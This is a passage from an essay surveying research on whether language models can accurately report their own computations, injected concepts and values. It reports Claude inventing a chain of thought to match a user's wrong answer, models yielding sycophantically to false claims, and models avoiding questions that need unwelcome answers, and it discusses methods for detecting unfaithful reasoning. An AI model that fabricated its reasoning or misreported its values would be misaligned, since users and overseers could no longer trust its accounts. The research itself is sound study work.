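This is still one sum in one model. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to present successes. The substitute network is also imperfect, so the model might have done some carrying in a part of the computation that the trace missed. But other models don't seem to use the school method either. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a kind of spiral, and proposes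 that they add by combining positions on it, much as one adds turns of a clock hand. On a dial with ten marks, 36 is six-tenths of a turn past zero and 59 is nine-tenths:

0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 turns

The hand ends half a turn past zero, at 5, the last digit of the sum. This method doesn't involve carrying a 1 either.

Lindsey and colleagues found a plainer fabrication in a chain of thought. One problem required Claude to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, and multiply it by 5. The user said he had worked it out by hand and got 4. The researchers traced the model's computation and found that it divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then presented that as the cosine. When they changed the user's answer, the model's steps changed to match. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model did calculate the square root of 64, and it kept to the right answer whatever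 the user suggested.

Claude therefore wrote both a faithful chain of thought and an invented one, and a reader could easily have mistaken the invented one for the steps Claude actually used. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) try to detect this kind of unfaithfulness in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. They translate a model's internal activity into words as it writes each part of its reasoning, then train a classifier to recognize when the reasoning is becoming unfaithful. They report that the method works across different datasets and types of model. If so, the internal activity contains evidence of unfaithfulness that a reader of the text would miss.

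### Explanations learned from people

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices with plausible theories from their culture, and the addition case looks very similar. Most people know the standard way to add 36 and 59, so an observer who knew nothing about the inside of Claude would have guessed that it carried the 1. Claude's own report was no more accurate than that guess.

But the model's explanations may resemble human ones because it learned them from human writing. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations people had written, but had to learn the addition itself without any such guide. If so, the resemblance gives little support to the idea that learned minds in general misdescribe themselves.

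The addition example is an even weaker parallel than this suggests, because the people who wrote those explanations may well have been right about how they add. Someone who learned to carry the 1 at school often does carry it. In that case, the model gave an accurate human explanation that doesn't describe how the model itself adds, rather than repeating a human mistake.

Copying human explanations can't fully explain the model's error, though. The model learned from its training to describe carrying, but it had just computed the sum by another method and still gave the wrong explanation. Perhaps it had no usable access to what it had done. It may equally have had some access that training never taught it to use. Human writing contains many descriptions of carrying the 1, but almost none of estimating the total and looking up the last digit at the same time. Learning to predict such writing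 would do little to train a model to describe its own arithmetic accurately, even if it could.

### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the choice-blindness experiment to 15 language models. Each model chose the better reply in 200 pairs of chatbot replies and explained each choice. Wu then calmly told the model that it had preferred the other reply and asked what made that reply stronger. In a pilot conversation, DeepSeek-V3 had called one reply unhelpful and repetitive. After Wu told it that it had chosen that reply, the model described the same reply as focused and clear.

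Most of the models were harder to fool. Nine accepted the false attribution no more than 1.5 percent of the time, while the other six accepted it between 4 and 33 percent of the time. Wu also ran a version in which the models first gave only the letter of their choice, without reasons. Four models then accepted significantly more false attributions, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 52 percent. Six models still caught nearly all of them. Wu concludes that some models had noticed the mismatch by comparing the new statement with their earlier reasons rather than by monitoring themselves.

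However, the model's input still included its earlier choice in both versions. The person in the card trick had only her memory, whereas the model was more like someone who is told she ticked the other box while the form is in front of her. It could correct the mistake by reading, so if it accepted the mistake, it may have been going along with the user. In a separate test, Wu correctly stated what the models had chosen but said that the other reply was much better and that they should reconsider. Across 13 models, the median rate of giving in was 91 percent. This measures deference, since the models could give in without being confused about what they had chosen.

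Wu also gave the comparison task to 50 people and secretly swapped their chosen replies. They failed to report 91 percent of the swaps, but this figure can't be compared directly with those for the models, because the page no longer showed people which reply they had picked. A closer test would also delete the model's first answer, so that it had no record of choosing. The model could still suspect a swap by judging the pair again, since the same weights would usually lead to the same choice, but anyone else with a copy of the model could do that too.

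## Testing for privileged access in language models

A model's correct description of itself may contain only what anyone could have worked out from the outside. To demonstrate privileged access, researchers have to show that the model does better than an observer with the same outside evidence, as Morris and colleagues did for people choosing homes and films. With a language model, the result depends heavily on who the observer is. Someone who reads a single conversation has little evidence. Someone with a copy of the model can ask it ten thousand questions, and someone with its weights can also record every activation. A model might have information about itself that the reader can't get but the other two could easily find.

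### The patient and the thermometer

A language model gives every possible next word a score. A simple program then turns the scores into probabilities and draws a word at random. Users can adjust this last step with a setting called the *sampling temperature*, T. If word *i* has the score zᵢ, its probability is

P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

where the sum covers all the possible words. Suppose the only candidates after "The elephant was" are "grey", "wise" and "purple", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 0.5, "grey" has an 87 percent chance and "purple" 2 percent. At 1.5, "grey" has a 56 percent chance and "purple" 15 percent. A high temperature therefore makes the text more surprising, although the model's scores for this word are the same in both cases.

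Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked a Google Gemini model to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge whether its own sampling temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, the model wrote, "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth," and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "quivering scents", and answered "high".

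Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection. They define a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. Here the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the answer. The definition excludes another Gemini model's description of how it composed a poem. That model claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not do, and they concluded that it was imitating human writers.

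Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), think this definition is too easy to satisfy. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. The man can correctly say that he has a fever, and the fever caused his report, but he learned about it the way anyone else could, by looking at the thermometer. Song and colleagues propose that an AI introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They reason that if an outside evaluator could do just as well, we would gain little by asking the model.

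Researchers tested four newer models from OpenAI and Google at temperatures from 0 to 2, asking for factual, neutral or crazy sentences. The models nearly always called their temperature high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. In a second test, the researchers compared each model's judgment of its own temperature with other models' judgments from the same prompt and sentence. Accuracy was no better than chance, and the models judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models did.

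These models did not report their temperature accurately, so they failed to introspect on it even by the lighter definition. But temperature is awkward to ask about because it takes effect only after the network has computed its scores. The model could still infer it in a way that a reader could not. Its stored activations from earlier words contain information about which next words it gave high probability, so it could in principle detect that unlikely ones kept appearing. One short sentence offers few chances to detect this, so the result is weak evidence about whether models can report on their activations in general.

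### Predicting one's own behaviour

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from records of it. The first model still predicted itself better than the second did, so it must have used something about itself that the second had not learned from the records.

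According to Comșa and Shanahan, the advantage was small and held only for short tasks. Binder and colleagues also recognized that the model might be simulating itself. If asked whether its reply to "Name an animal" would start with a vowel, a model could work out internally that it would say "otter" and then check the first letter. A person can similarly predict what she would order in a restaurant by imagining the menu, without knowing why she likes fish.

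Self-simulation gives the model an advantage over a rival that has only the records. It gives little or no advantage over a tester with a copy of the model, who can ask the copy to name an animal. Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald raise another objection, that models generally predict similar models better than dissimilar ones. A model is more similar to itself than to any other, so it should predict itself best even if it has no special faculty for self-knowledge.

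Later experiments asked models about their activations instead of their answers. Li Ji-An and colleagues showed Llama models sentences about everyday actions, each with a label computed from the model's own activations. The models then labeled new sentences, often correctly. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that this doesn't show that the models consulted their activations. In one version, the labels came from a classifier trained on the activations to tell wrong acts from acceptable ones. A model could therefore label a sentence about a parent telling a baby "I hate you" by judging whether the act was wrong.

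Singh and colleagues tested this by shuffling the "right" and "wrong" labels before training the classifier. The new labels still depended on the model's activations, but no longer on whether the act was wrong. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always giving the more common label. In another version of the task, the labels came from the direction in which the activations varied most. A simple classifier given only the numbers that represent the words before the network's first layer matched or beat the model.

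They found the same problem in an experiment by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who gave models false information, such as that a painter from Paris had worked in London. Steinmetz Yalon's team measured how strongly the true and false answers showed up in the activations, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the models to predict which group each result fell into. The table compares the models with a classifier that was given only two names, the subject of the statement and the false answer.

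| What had to be predicted | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, strength of true answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, strength of false answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, strength of true answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, strength of false answer | 42% | 50% |

The comparison is slightly uneven because the models learned from 30 examples and the classifiers from about 450. Still, the classifiers' success shows that a model could have done this well without access to its activations, so the model's success is not evidence of such access.

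The results with shuffled labels are weaker evidence than they may seem, because after shuffling, the classifier picks out an arbitrary pattern in thousands of numbers. A person who could accurately report her moods would probably also fail to report an arbitrary pattern in her neurons. Singh and colleagues claim only that these experiments fail to establish privileged access, not that models lack it.

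### Adding "bread" to the activations

If a model can always work out the right answer from its input, researchers testing for privileged access need to change its internal state without changing the input. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) did this with Claude models, using a technique called *concept injection*.

To make a vector for bread, he asked the model to tell him about bread and recorded the activations in one layer just before it replied. A *vector* is simply a list of numbers. He then subtracted the average activations from the same request about other words:

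v = a(bread) − a(other words)

The result represents whatever is distinctive about being about to discuss bread. Later, while the model was processing an unrelated text, he added a multiple of this vector to the activations h in that layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here α is the strength of the injection. If the vector were (3, 0, −1) and the current activations were (0, 5, 2), an injection of strength 2 would change the activations to (6, 5, 0). Vectors in real models contain thousands of numbers.

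Lindsey told the model that he could inject thoughts into its network and would do so on half the trials. He then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection began just before this question and continued throughout the answer. To count as a success, the answer had to be coherent, name the right concept, and report the injection before mentioning that concept. Without the last requirement, the model might have written "bread" because of the injection, then inferred from the odd word in its own text that something was wrong. In one such case, the model denied detecting anything, said its mental state felt like its "typical amphitheaters", and then corrected itself.

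Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers among the nine released models he tested, succeeded about 20 percent of the time with the most effective layer and strength. The released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. So a "yes" from the model was good evidence of an injection, but a "no" was not. Suppose the model detects a fifth of injections and never raises a false alarm. When it says no, the probability that someone injected a thought falls only from 50 to 44 percent:

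0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.44

Lindsey tested whether injections simply make a model more likely to say yes. He injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answered no, and found no increase in yes answers. He also tested whether an injection makes the model more likely to talk about the injected concept, such as bread, and the model reports an injected thought as the easiest way to do so. He invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded at reporting the injected thought in 18 percent of 50 trials.

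The model did much worse when Lindsey didn't explain the experiment. Asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes in 42 percent of trials with an injection and 20 percent without, but just 2 of the 50 answers with an injection suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. Even its successful answers often included details, such as an emotional reaction to the injection, that he could not verify and thought the model might have made up.

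### Did you mean to say that?

Lindsey also tested whether a model uses its earlier activations when nobody mentions injections. He showed it a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. Then he asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said it was an accident.

But if he had injected the vector for bread while the model was reading the sentence, it was more likely to accept the word as its own. In one example, it also invented a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting bread only after the word had appeared, did not have the same effect. The model's answer therefore depended on earlier activations that a reader of the transcript couldn't see. Like people in the card trick, the model explained a choice it had never made, but here the experimenter had also tampered with the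 internal evidence that the choice wasn't its own.

It is less clear whether this evidence recorded what the model had intended to say. The injection may have made the sentence itself seem related to bread, so that "bread" looked like a reasonable answer. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence word for word, but it could presumably have done that while misjudging what the sentence was about. He accepts that the model might draw on anything from the original words to a fully formed intention. Whichever it used, the model had privileged access compared with a reader of the transcript, but it had access to what it had meant only if it used an intention.

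### When in doubt, guess "apple"

In Lindsey's result, it is easier to explain how the model names the injected concept than how it notices the injection, though the naming looks like the most impressive part. Injecting a bread vector makes a model more likely to write about bread. If the model notices something odd and starts to say what it is, the injection may supply the right word without the model having recognized the concept.

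*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested this explanation on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in up to 54 percent of its usable answers but named the right concept in at most 14 percent. Neither model reported an injection in the 80 trials without one.

"Apple" made up 75 percent of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers that named a concept, and it was also Llama's most common mistake. The wrong guesses seemed unrelated to the concept the researchers had injected, whereas a model that partly recognized the concept should sometimes guess something close, such as "flour" for bread. The guesses other than "apple" also tended to be pleasant, concrete words. When the researchers simply asked Qwen to name a word, it gave "apple" a 97 percent probability.

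Two more of their results suggest that the model doesn't identify the concept at the moment it detects the injection. Stopping the injection before Qwen began its answer hardly affected how often it reported one, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection had been in the second half of the network. Qwen's wrong guesses also came about 12 words into the answer on average, while the right concept took up to 43 words to appear.

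Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. In their view, the model detects that something has happened, then makes up what it was. The comparison works for the wrong guesses, but the shoppers in the stocking study gave false reasons that were at least plausible, whereas "apple" seems to be only Qwen's default guess.

Detection also needed more careful checks, because at many layers an injection made Qwen just as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Its reports about itself at those layers are hard to trust, so the researchers concentrated on settings where it reported its own injections more often than another model's. Even at one of these settings, Qwen said in 29 percent of coherent trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16 percent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections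 more often than it made either of these claims, so a general tendency to say yes probably accounts for some of the reports but does not seem to explain all of them.

The model may still have information about the concept when it guesses wrong. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues injected a concept early in a conversation and then stopped. Lederman and Mahowald accept that the model's stored activations still contained information about which concept was injected. They reply that the model might not recognize that information, much as someone may forget a shopping list that is still in their pocket.

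### An injection or a strange prompt?

Singh and colleagues accept that models detect something in these experiments, but ask what it is. In Lindsey's trials, an injection was the only unusual thing that happened, so a model that could only tell that something was odd would score the same as one that could tell that someone had altered its activations.

They therefore added a third kind of trial, called "gaslight". They injected nothing, but put a passage before the question telling the model, for example, that it was obsessed with sushi and had to mention it in every response. A model that specifically detects changes to its activations should not report an injection in these trials.

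When the only possible answers were "injection" and "no injection", Google's Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 11 percent of trials with a real one, none of the ordinary trials, and 48.5 percent of the gaslight trials. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B made the same kind of mistake in the gaslight trials. Without those trials, Gemma's results would look like a weaker version of Lindsey's.

This test is a little unfair because it gave the model no way to report that the prompt had caused its focus on sushi. The researchers therefore also ran a version with a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt. The table shows how Llama 3.1 70B answered when they posed the question as a conversation.

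| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

The model clearly responded to real injections, since it answered "nothing" in only 22 percent of those trials. But it was almost as likely to attribute the effect to the prompt as to an injection. When the question gave the same options in the form of a plain instruction, its answers were close to chance.

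The last row is odd because the instruction to obsess over a concept was in the prompt, so anyone reading it could have given the right answer, yet the model missed the manipulation more than half the time. Perhaps it treated the passage as an ordinary request, or didn't understand what the researchers meant by manipulation. Its mistakes on these trials may therefore reflect how it read the question more than its access to its activations. The even split on real injections is better evidence that it detected only that something was unusual.

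Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models, because outsiders have no access to their activations. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude could name an injected concept and also copy out the sentence it was reading at the time. That suggests Claude didn't mistake the injection for text, but doesn't show that it could tell an injected obsession from one it had read about.

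### How the alarm works

Researchers can inspect a network directly, so they can also look for the mechanism behind these reports. Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, did this for Gemma 3 27B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026).

They found a group of features, which they call *gates*, that push the model towards answering "no" and are normally active when someone asks about an injected thought. Earlier in the network, very many other features each respond weakly to particular kinds of disturbance. When enough of these early features become active, they suppress the gates, and the model can answer "yes". Different concepts activate different early features, but they all act on many of the same gates.

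The researchers tested this by changing the gates directly. When they set the most important gates to their no-injection values during an injection, the model's detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they instead gave the gates their injection values without an injection, the model reported an injection in up to 25 percent of trials. Naming the concept depended mostly on other parts of the network, in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's findings.

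Gemma did not have this ability after its initial training on text, when it reported an injection about 40 percent of the time whether or not there was one. The developers of another model, OLMo, have published copies from each stage of its training. In OLMo, the ability appeared only with *preference training*, in which developers show a model a better and a worse reply and train it to favour the better one. Training it to imitate good replies did not have this effect. Nobody was trying to teach these models to detect injections, so some access to activations can arise as a by-product of ordinary training.

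Training can also hide a model's ability to introspect. Developers often train models to decline certain requests and to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed a pattern of activation associated with refusing, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 percent. In a separate experiment, they trained a single vector to improve detection and added it to the model's activations. This raised the detection rate by 75 percentage points on concepts not used in training, with no false alarms. Macar and colleagues also report that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues raised a Qwen model's detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 percent without any training, by adding accurate information to the prompt about how introspection might work in a model.

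The low success rates in earlier experiments are therefore weak evidence about the limits of what a model could report. But Singh and colleagues warn that training a model specifically to detect injections may give it a new mechanism for that one task. If so, its success after training doesn't show that it could detect injections before.

### Reacting to a state and representing it

Singh and colleagues also think that introspection in the strong sense requires both privileged access and a *second-order* representation, meaning a representation of another of the model's own internal states. Unlike the thought that bread is cheap, the thought that one keeps thinking about bread is second-order, because it is about one's own thoughts.

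A report can depend on an internal state without involving any such representation. Suppose a model contains a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in one layer become unusually large. The rule might detect injections very accurately, and an outsider who could read only the text could not match it. But the rule only reacts to large numbers and doesn't represent them as a change in the model's own processing. Lindsey also makes this kind of representation one of his criteria for introspection, and says his experiments provide only indirect evidence of it.

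Singh and colleagues admit that they have no direct test of whether one of a model's states represents another, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes this true. They suggest that a feature representing "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, and that the model should use it for other purposes, such as becoming more cautious about its answers. Researchers could also make the activations large without an injection, or inject something without making them large, and see whether the feature responds to the size or the injection.

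The circuit in Gemma doesn't settle the question. It is more complicated than a single threshold and responds to many kinds of disturbance, as a real monitor should. But it might still be only an elaborate detector whose output directly makes the model say "yes".

Whether this matters depends on why we want the report. A smoke alarm has no concept of fire, but people sensibly rely on it, and an AI that reliably reported tampering would likewise be useful even if nothing in it represented tampering. However, a smoke alarm also goes off when someone makes toast, and it does not detect carbon monoxide. An AI with a simple alarm could fail in the same way when it met interference that its training had not covered, so we would need to know what the alarm responds to before relying on it in new situations.

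### A passing concept and a lasting value

Even if a future model could detect and name every injected concept, and never mistook a strange prompt for tampering, it might not know its own values. Researchers add an injected concept for only a few sentences, and Gemma's circuit detects the disturbance to the network's usual activity. A value acquired in training is part of that usual activity. If training had made a model slightly favour its developer's products, it would favour them in every relevant conversation, and there might be nothing unusual for such a circuit to detect.

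Perfect access to its current activations would not be enough for a model to know its values either, because a value shows only across many choices. To learn how often a laptop's brand sways its recommendations, for example, the model would need to simulate its choices in many situations, or retrieve the fact if training had stored it. Binder and colleagues' models could do such simulation only for short tasks.

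Lederman and Mahowald limit their conclusions to injections and say that a model may know about its preferences through a different mechanism. If so, a model that fails to detect an injected thought about bread might still report its preferences accurately. To test this, researchers need preferences they can measure independently. Plunkett and colleagues obtained them by training models to make choices according to randomly chosen weights.

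## What language models say about their own values

A model can report a value correctly only if it has one. A person who has never weighed money against free time may have no preference between them until someone asks. A language model may be in the same position if its priorities change whenever a user rewords the question. Researchers therefore have to find out whether a model's values are stable before they can check whether it describes them accurately.

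### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested stability by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes ranged from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options.

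They then gave each outcome a *utility*, a score that is higher the more the model prefers the outcome. Because a model's answers can vary, each utility has a mean, μ, and a variance, σ², which measures how much it fluctuates. The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns the result of the division into a probability. A result of 0 gives 50 percent, and a result of 1 gives 84 percent. If $500,000 has a mean of 1.2, a kayak has a mean of 0.2, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should take the money 84 percent of the time.

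A computer finds the utilities, each with a mean and a variance, that best fit a model's answers. These utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to $10, and $10 to a kayak. If a model chose by tossing a coin, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would be circular, but in the largest models fewer than 1 percent were.

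GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, ranked outcomes in nearly the same way when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options, or asked in the middle of a programming task. The researchers could also predict a large model's utilities from its activations while it read a single outcome, before it had anything to compare. This suggests that large models don't make up the whole ranking at the moment of choosing. But the activations might encode only something related to the ranking, such as how good an outcome is for people.

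Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that the model may deny preferring one country's people if asked directly. If they are right about the preference, that denial is a false report of the model's values.

### Adding "no preference"

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubted that GPT-4o had this preference. They asked it to compare saving a person from one of the same countries with saving a person from another. When the answers ran from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B" with no neutral option, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. When the scale included "no preference", GPT-4o chose that option for every pair.

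Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 survey questions on subjects such as the importance of religion, and either reversed the order of the answers or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between people's answers in two countries. In a separate hiring task, the models compared cover letters written to express contrasting cultural values. Asking the models for reasons before the rating changed some of their preferences considerably. The researchers conclude that a model's answers are largely constructed in response to how they are requested.

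However, GPT-4o's neutral answers don't show that it is neutral. Fine-tuning may have taught it that "all lives count equally" is the right thing to say. Similarly, a manager may sincerely say in a survey that she has no favourites, yet promote the same sort of person whenever she has to pick one. On the other hand, a forced choice can make a tiny preference look important, because a model that leans very slightly but consistently towards one country will pick it nearly every time.

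### Why the measurements disagree

The two teams treat sensitivity to layout differently. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It always chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. They infer that always answering "A" expresses indifference, so they average over both orders and record a 50–50 preference. Khan and colleagues count a shift caused by answer layout as evidence against a stable preference. A model that is indifferent about many things could therefore do well in one study and badly in the other.

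The range of options matters too. Suppose a model's utilities have a standard deviation of 2, and each new wording shifts every utility at random with a standard deviation of 0.5. The rankings from two wordings will then have an expected correlation of

2² / (2² + 0.5²) = 0.94

Now take options that are much closer together, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The same random shifts reduce the correlation to

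0.3² / (0.3² + 0.5²) = 0.26

The model is no less stable in the second case. It ranks asteroids and kayaks so far apart that a change of wording can't reverse their order, whereas it may rank two competent cover letters almost equally. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that, in economic choices, the order of a model's preferences is relatively stable but their strength is not, and that this instability becomes visible only when the model is nearly indifferent.

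Strength is what the claim about American and Japanese lives depends on. To calculate it, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives from each country:

U(N) = a · ln N + b

Here *b* is higher for a country the model favours, and *a* measures how much the model responds to the number of lives. If *a* is the same for two countries, the numbers of lives that the model treats as equal have the ratio

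N₁ / N₂ = e^((b₂ − b₁)/a)

Suppose the gap between the two values of *b* is 0.23. The exchange rate is then about 1.3 to 1 if *a* is 1, and about 10 to 1 if *a* is 0.1. So an exchange rate of 10 to 1 could come from a strong bias about nationality, or from a weak bias in a model that hardly distinguishes one life from ten.

Khan and colleagues compared one life with one life. A useful further test would ask GPT-4o to choose between ten lives and one, with "no preference" still available. If it still chose "no preference", we should suspect that it was declining to compare lives rather than valuing them equally.

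### GPT-4o changes its mind about Putin

Even a preference that survives a change of wording may depend on what the model has just written. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a positive or negative essay about Vladimir Putin, or one about a topic in statistics. They either ordered it to write a particular essay or said it was free to choose, but that one kind would be more useful to them. They then told it to ignore the essay and rate Putin according to its "true perceptions". Psychologists use this procedure because people's opinions typically move towards what they have written when they feel they chose to write it.

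The table shows the average ratings from 900 conversations, on a scale where 0 is the overall average and 1 is one standard deviation.

| Essay | Ordered to write it | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| Positive about Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Statistics | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Negative about Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

According to Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025), GPT-4o rated Putin's overall leadership 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale after choosing a positive essay than after choosing a negative one.

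Lehr and colleagues explain part of this by the fact that a language model predicts text that fits what came before, so praise tends to lead to more praise. This would happen even if the model had no choice about what to write, and about three quarters of the gap between the positive and negative essays appeared when GPT-4o was following orders. They argue that the rest resembles the human need for consistency, which depends on a sense of self. They also had another model rate the essays and found that differences in quality did not explain the effect of choice.

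Cummins and colleagues replied in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* that GPT-4o's ratings follow the tone of an essay no matter who wrote it. They added that apparently irrelevant features of a prompt can have extreme effects, so there is no need to assume that the model has anything like a self. Lehr and colleagues answered in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics the human pattern. They also presented new data that they say refute the objection.

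For the accuracy of self-reports, the change in the rating matters more than its cause. GPT-4o presented the rating as its own view, but that view depended on an essay the researchers had just requested. Some of the people whose opinions Strandberg and colleagues reversed still held the new opinion a week later, whereas GPT-4o starts every new conversation from its old position. A developer could therefore get the same answer about a value in a hundred new conversations and still not know what the model would favour after a day spent arguing the opposite.

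### When the model has to do what it chose

Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which people report, from *revealed preferences*, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) notes that people's stated preferences tend to reflect their ideals or what others would approve of. In most of these experiments, the language model doesn't receive what it picks, so its answers are closer to statements than to real choices. Mazeika and colleagues describe their main method as asking for stated preferences.

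In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and do the ones they picked. The models chose between shorter and longer versions of a task, between questions to answer, and between pieces of professional work. Several strongly favoured the option listed first or the one listed second, and the researchers corrected for this. More capable models again had stronger and more consistent preferences, although Wang and colleagues cite a parallel study by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate consistency.

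The models chose the short version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative. They also nearly always preferred questions designed to elicit what models write when they can write about anything, though this preference may reflect little more than what models already tend to write.

Another result bears more directly on honesty. The models avoided questions to which an honest answer would probably be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues measured this on the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings. A rating difference of D corresponds to a probability of being chosen of

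P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Questions likely to need an unwelcome answer scored 310 points lower, other features being equal, so a model would pick one only about 14 percent of the time. This figure is approximate because the models didn't fully agree on which questions had this feature. If a model told its users that it would always give them the hard truth, but avoided such questions whenever it could, its statement would be misleading even if every answer it gave was honest. Someone who checked only its answers would miss the avoidance.

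Models' stated values are also poor predictors of their decisions in realistic cases. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose between pairs of named values, and separately to choose what to do in dilemmas where those values conflict. The two resulting rankings of values correlated at −.12 for GPT-4o and −.32 for Claude. Both models ranked privacy fourteenth in their stated values but first in their decisions. Their decisions were also more consistent across contexts than their stated values were across wordings.

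We would expect a positive correlation if the models knew their priorities, and its absence matters more than the negative signs. But "privacy" in a list of values may not mean the same thing as a particular patient's medical records in a dilemma. Researchers also have to decide which value each action serves, and the dilemmas are hypothetical. In a similar experiment in *Alignment Revisited*, a model imagined controlling a runaway trolley. Wang and colleagues reject the term "revealed preference" for this experiment because the model had no reason to think it was making a real choice.

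*Mind the Gap* (2026) adds that the size of the gap between models' statements and their decisions depends on how researchers ask for them. In one version, models could answer a dilemma with "equal" or "it depends", and the researchers left those answers out of the ranking. This avoids counting an arbitrary choice as a firm preference, but the ranking then covers only the cases where a model chose a side.

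Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model's preferences affect how well it works. They calculated utilities for seven newer models, and these utilities predicted 94 percent of the choices not used in the calculation. They then asked each model to write a competition entry, such as an essay or a grant proposal, and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low.

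Other models, judging without knowing the outcome, preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome 51 percent of the time, no better than chance. The models writing the entries could have done better, since a plea to try hard produced the better entry 77 percent of the time. The sponsor did affect their work, since entries written for a harmful cause beat entries written for no cause only about 40 percent of the time.

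People can behave like this too. A professional translator may care more about one charity than another and translate equally well for both. But a value, as defined here, has to show across many choices and ways of acting. A model's statement that it cares more about saving one species than another may correctly predict what it picks from a list but not how hard it will work.

### How Macbeth chooses a flat

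In all these studies, researchers had to infer a model's true preferences from choices that may change with the question. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) made the comparison easier by training preferences into GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Their method resembles the one Morris and colleagues used with people choosing homes.

Researchers made up 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make. Macbeth was always choosing a flat, and Thor a refrigerator. Each character had five attribute weights, drawn at random between −100 and 100. Macbeth might get 80 for floor space and −60 for ceiling height, so he would like large flats with low ceilings. The researchers fine-tuned language models on 50 choices by each character, without mentioning the weights. They then calculated from the models' new choices which weights the models were using. In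 separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and say how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

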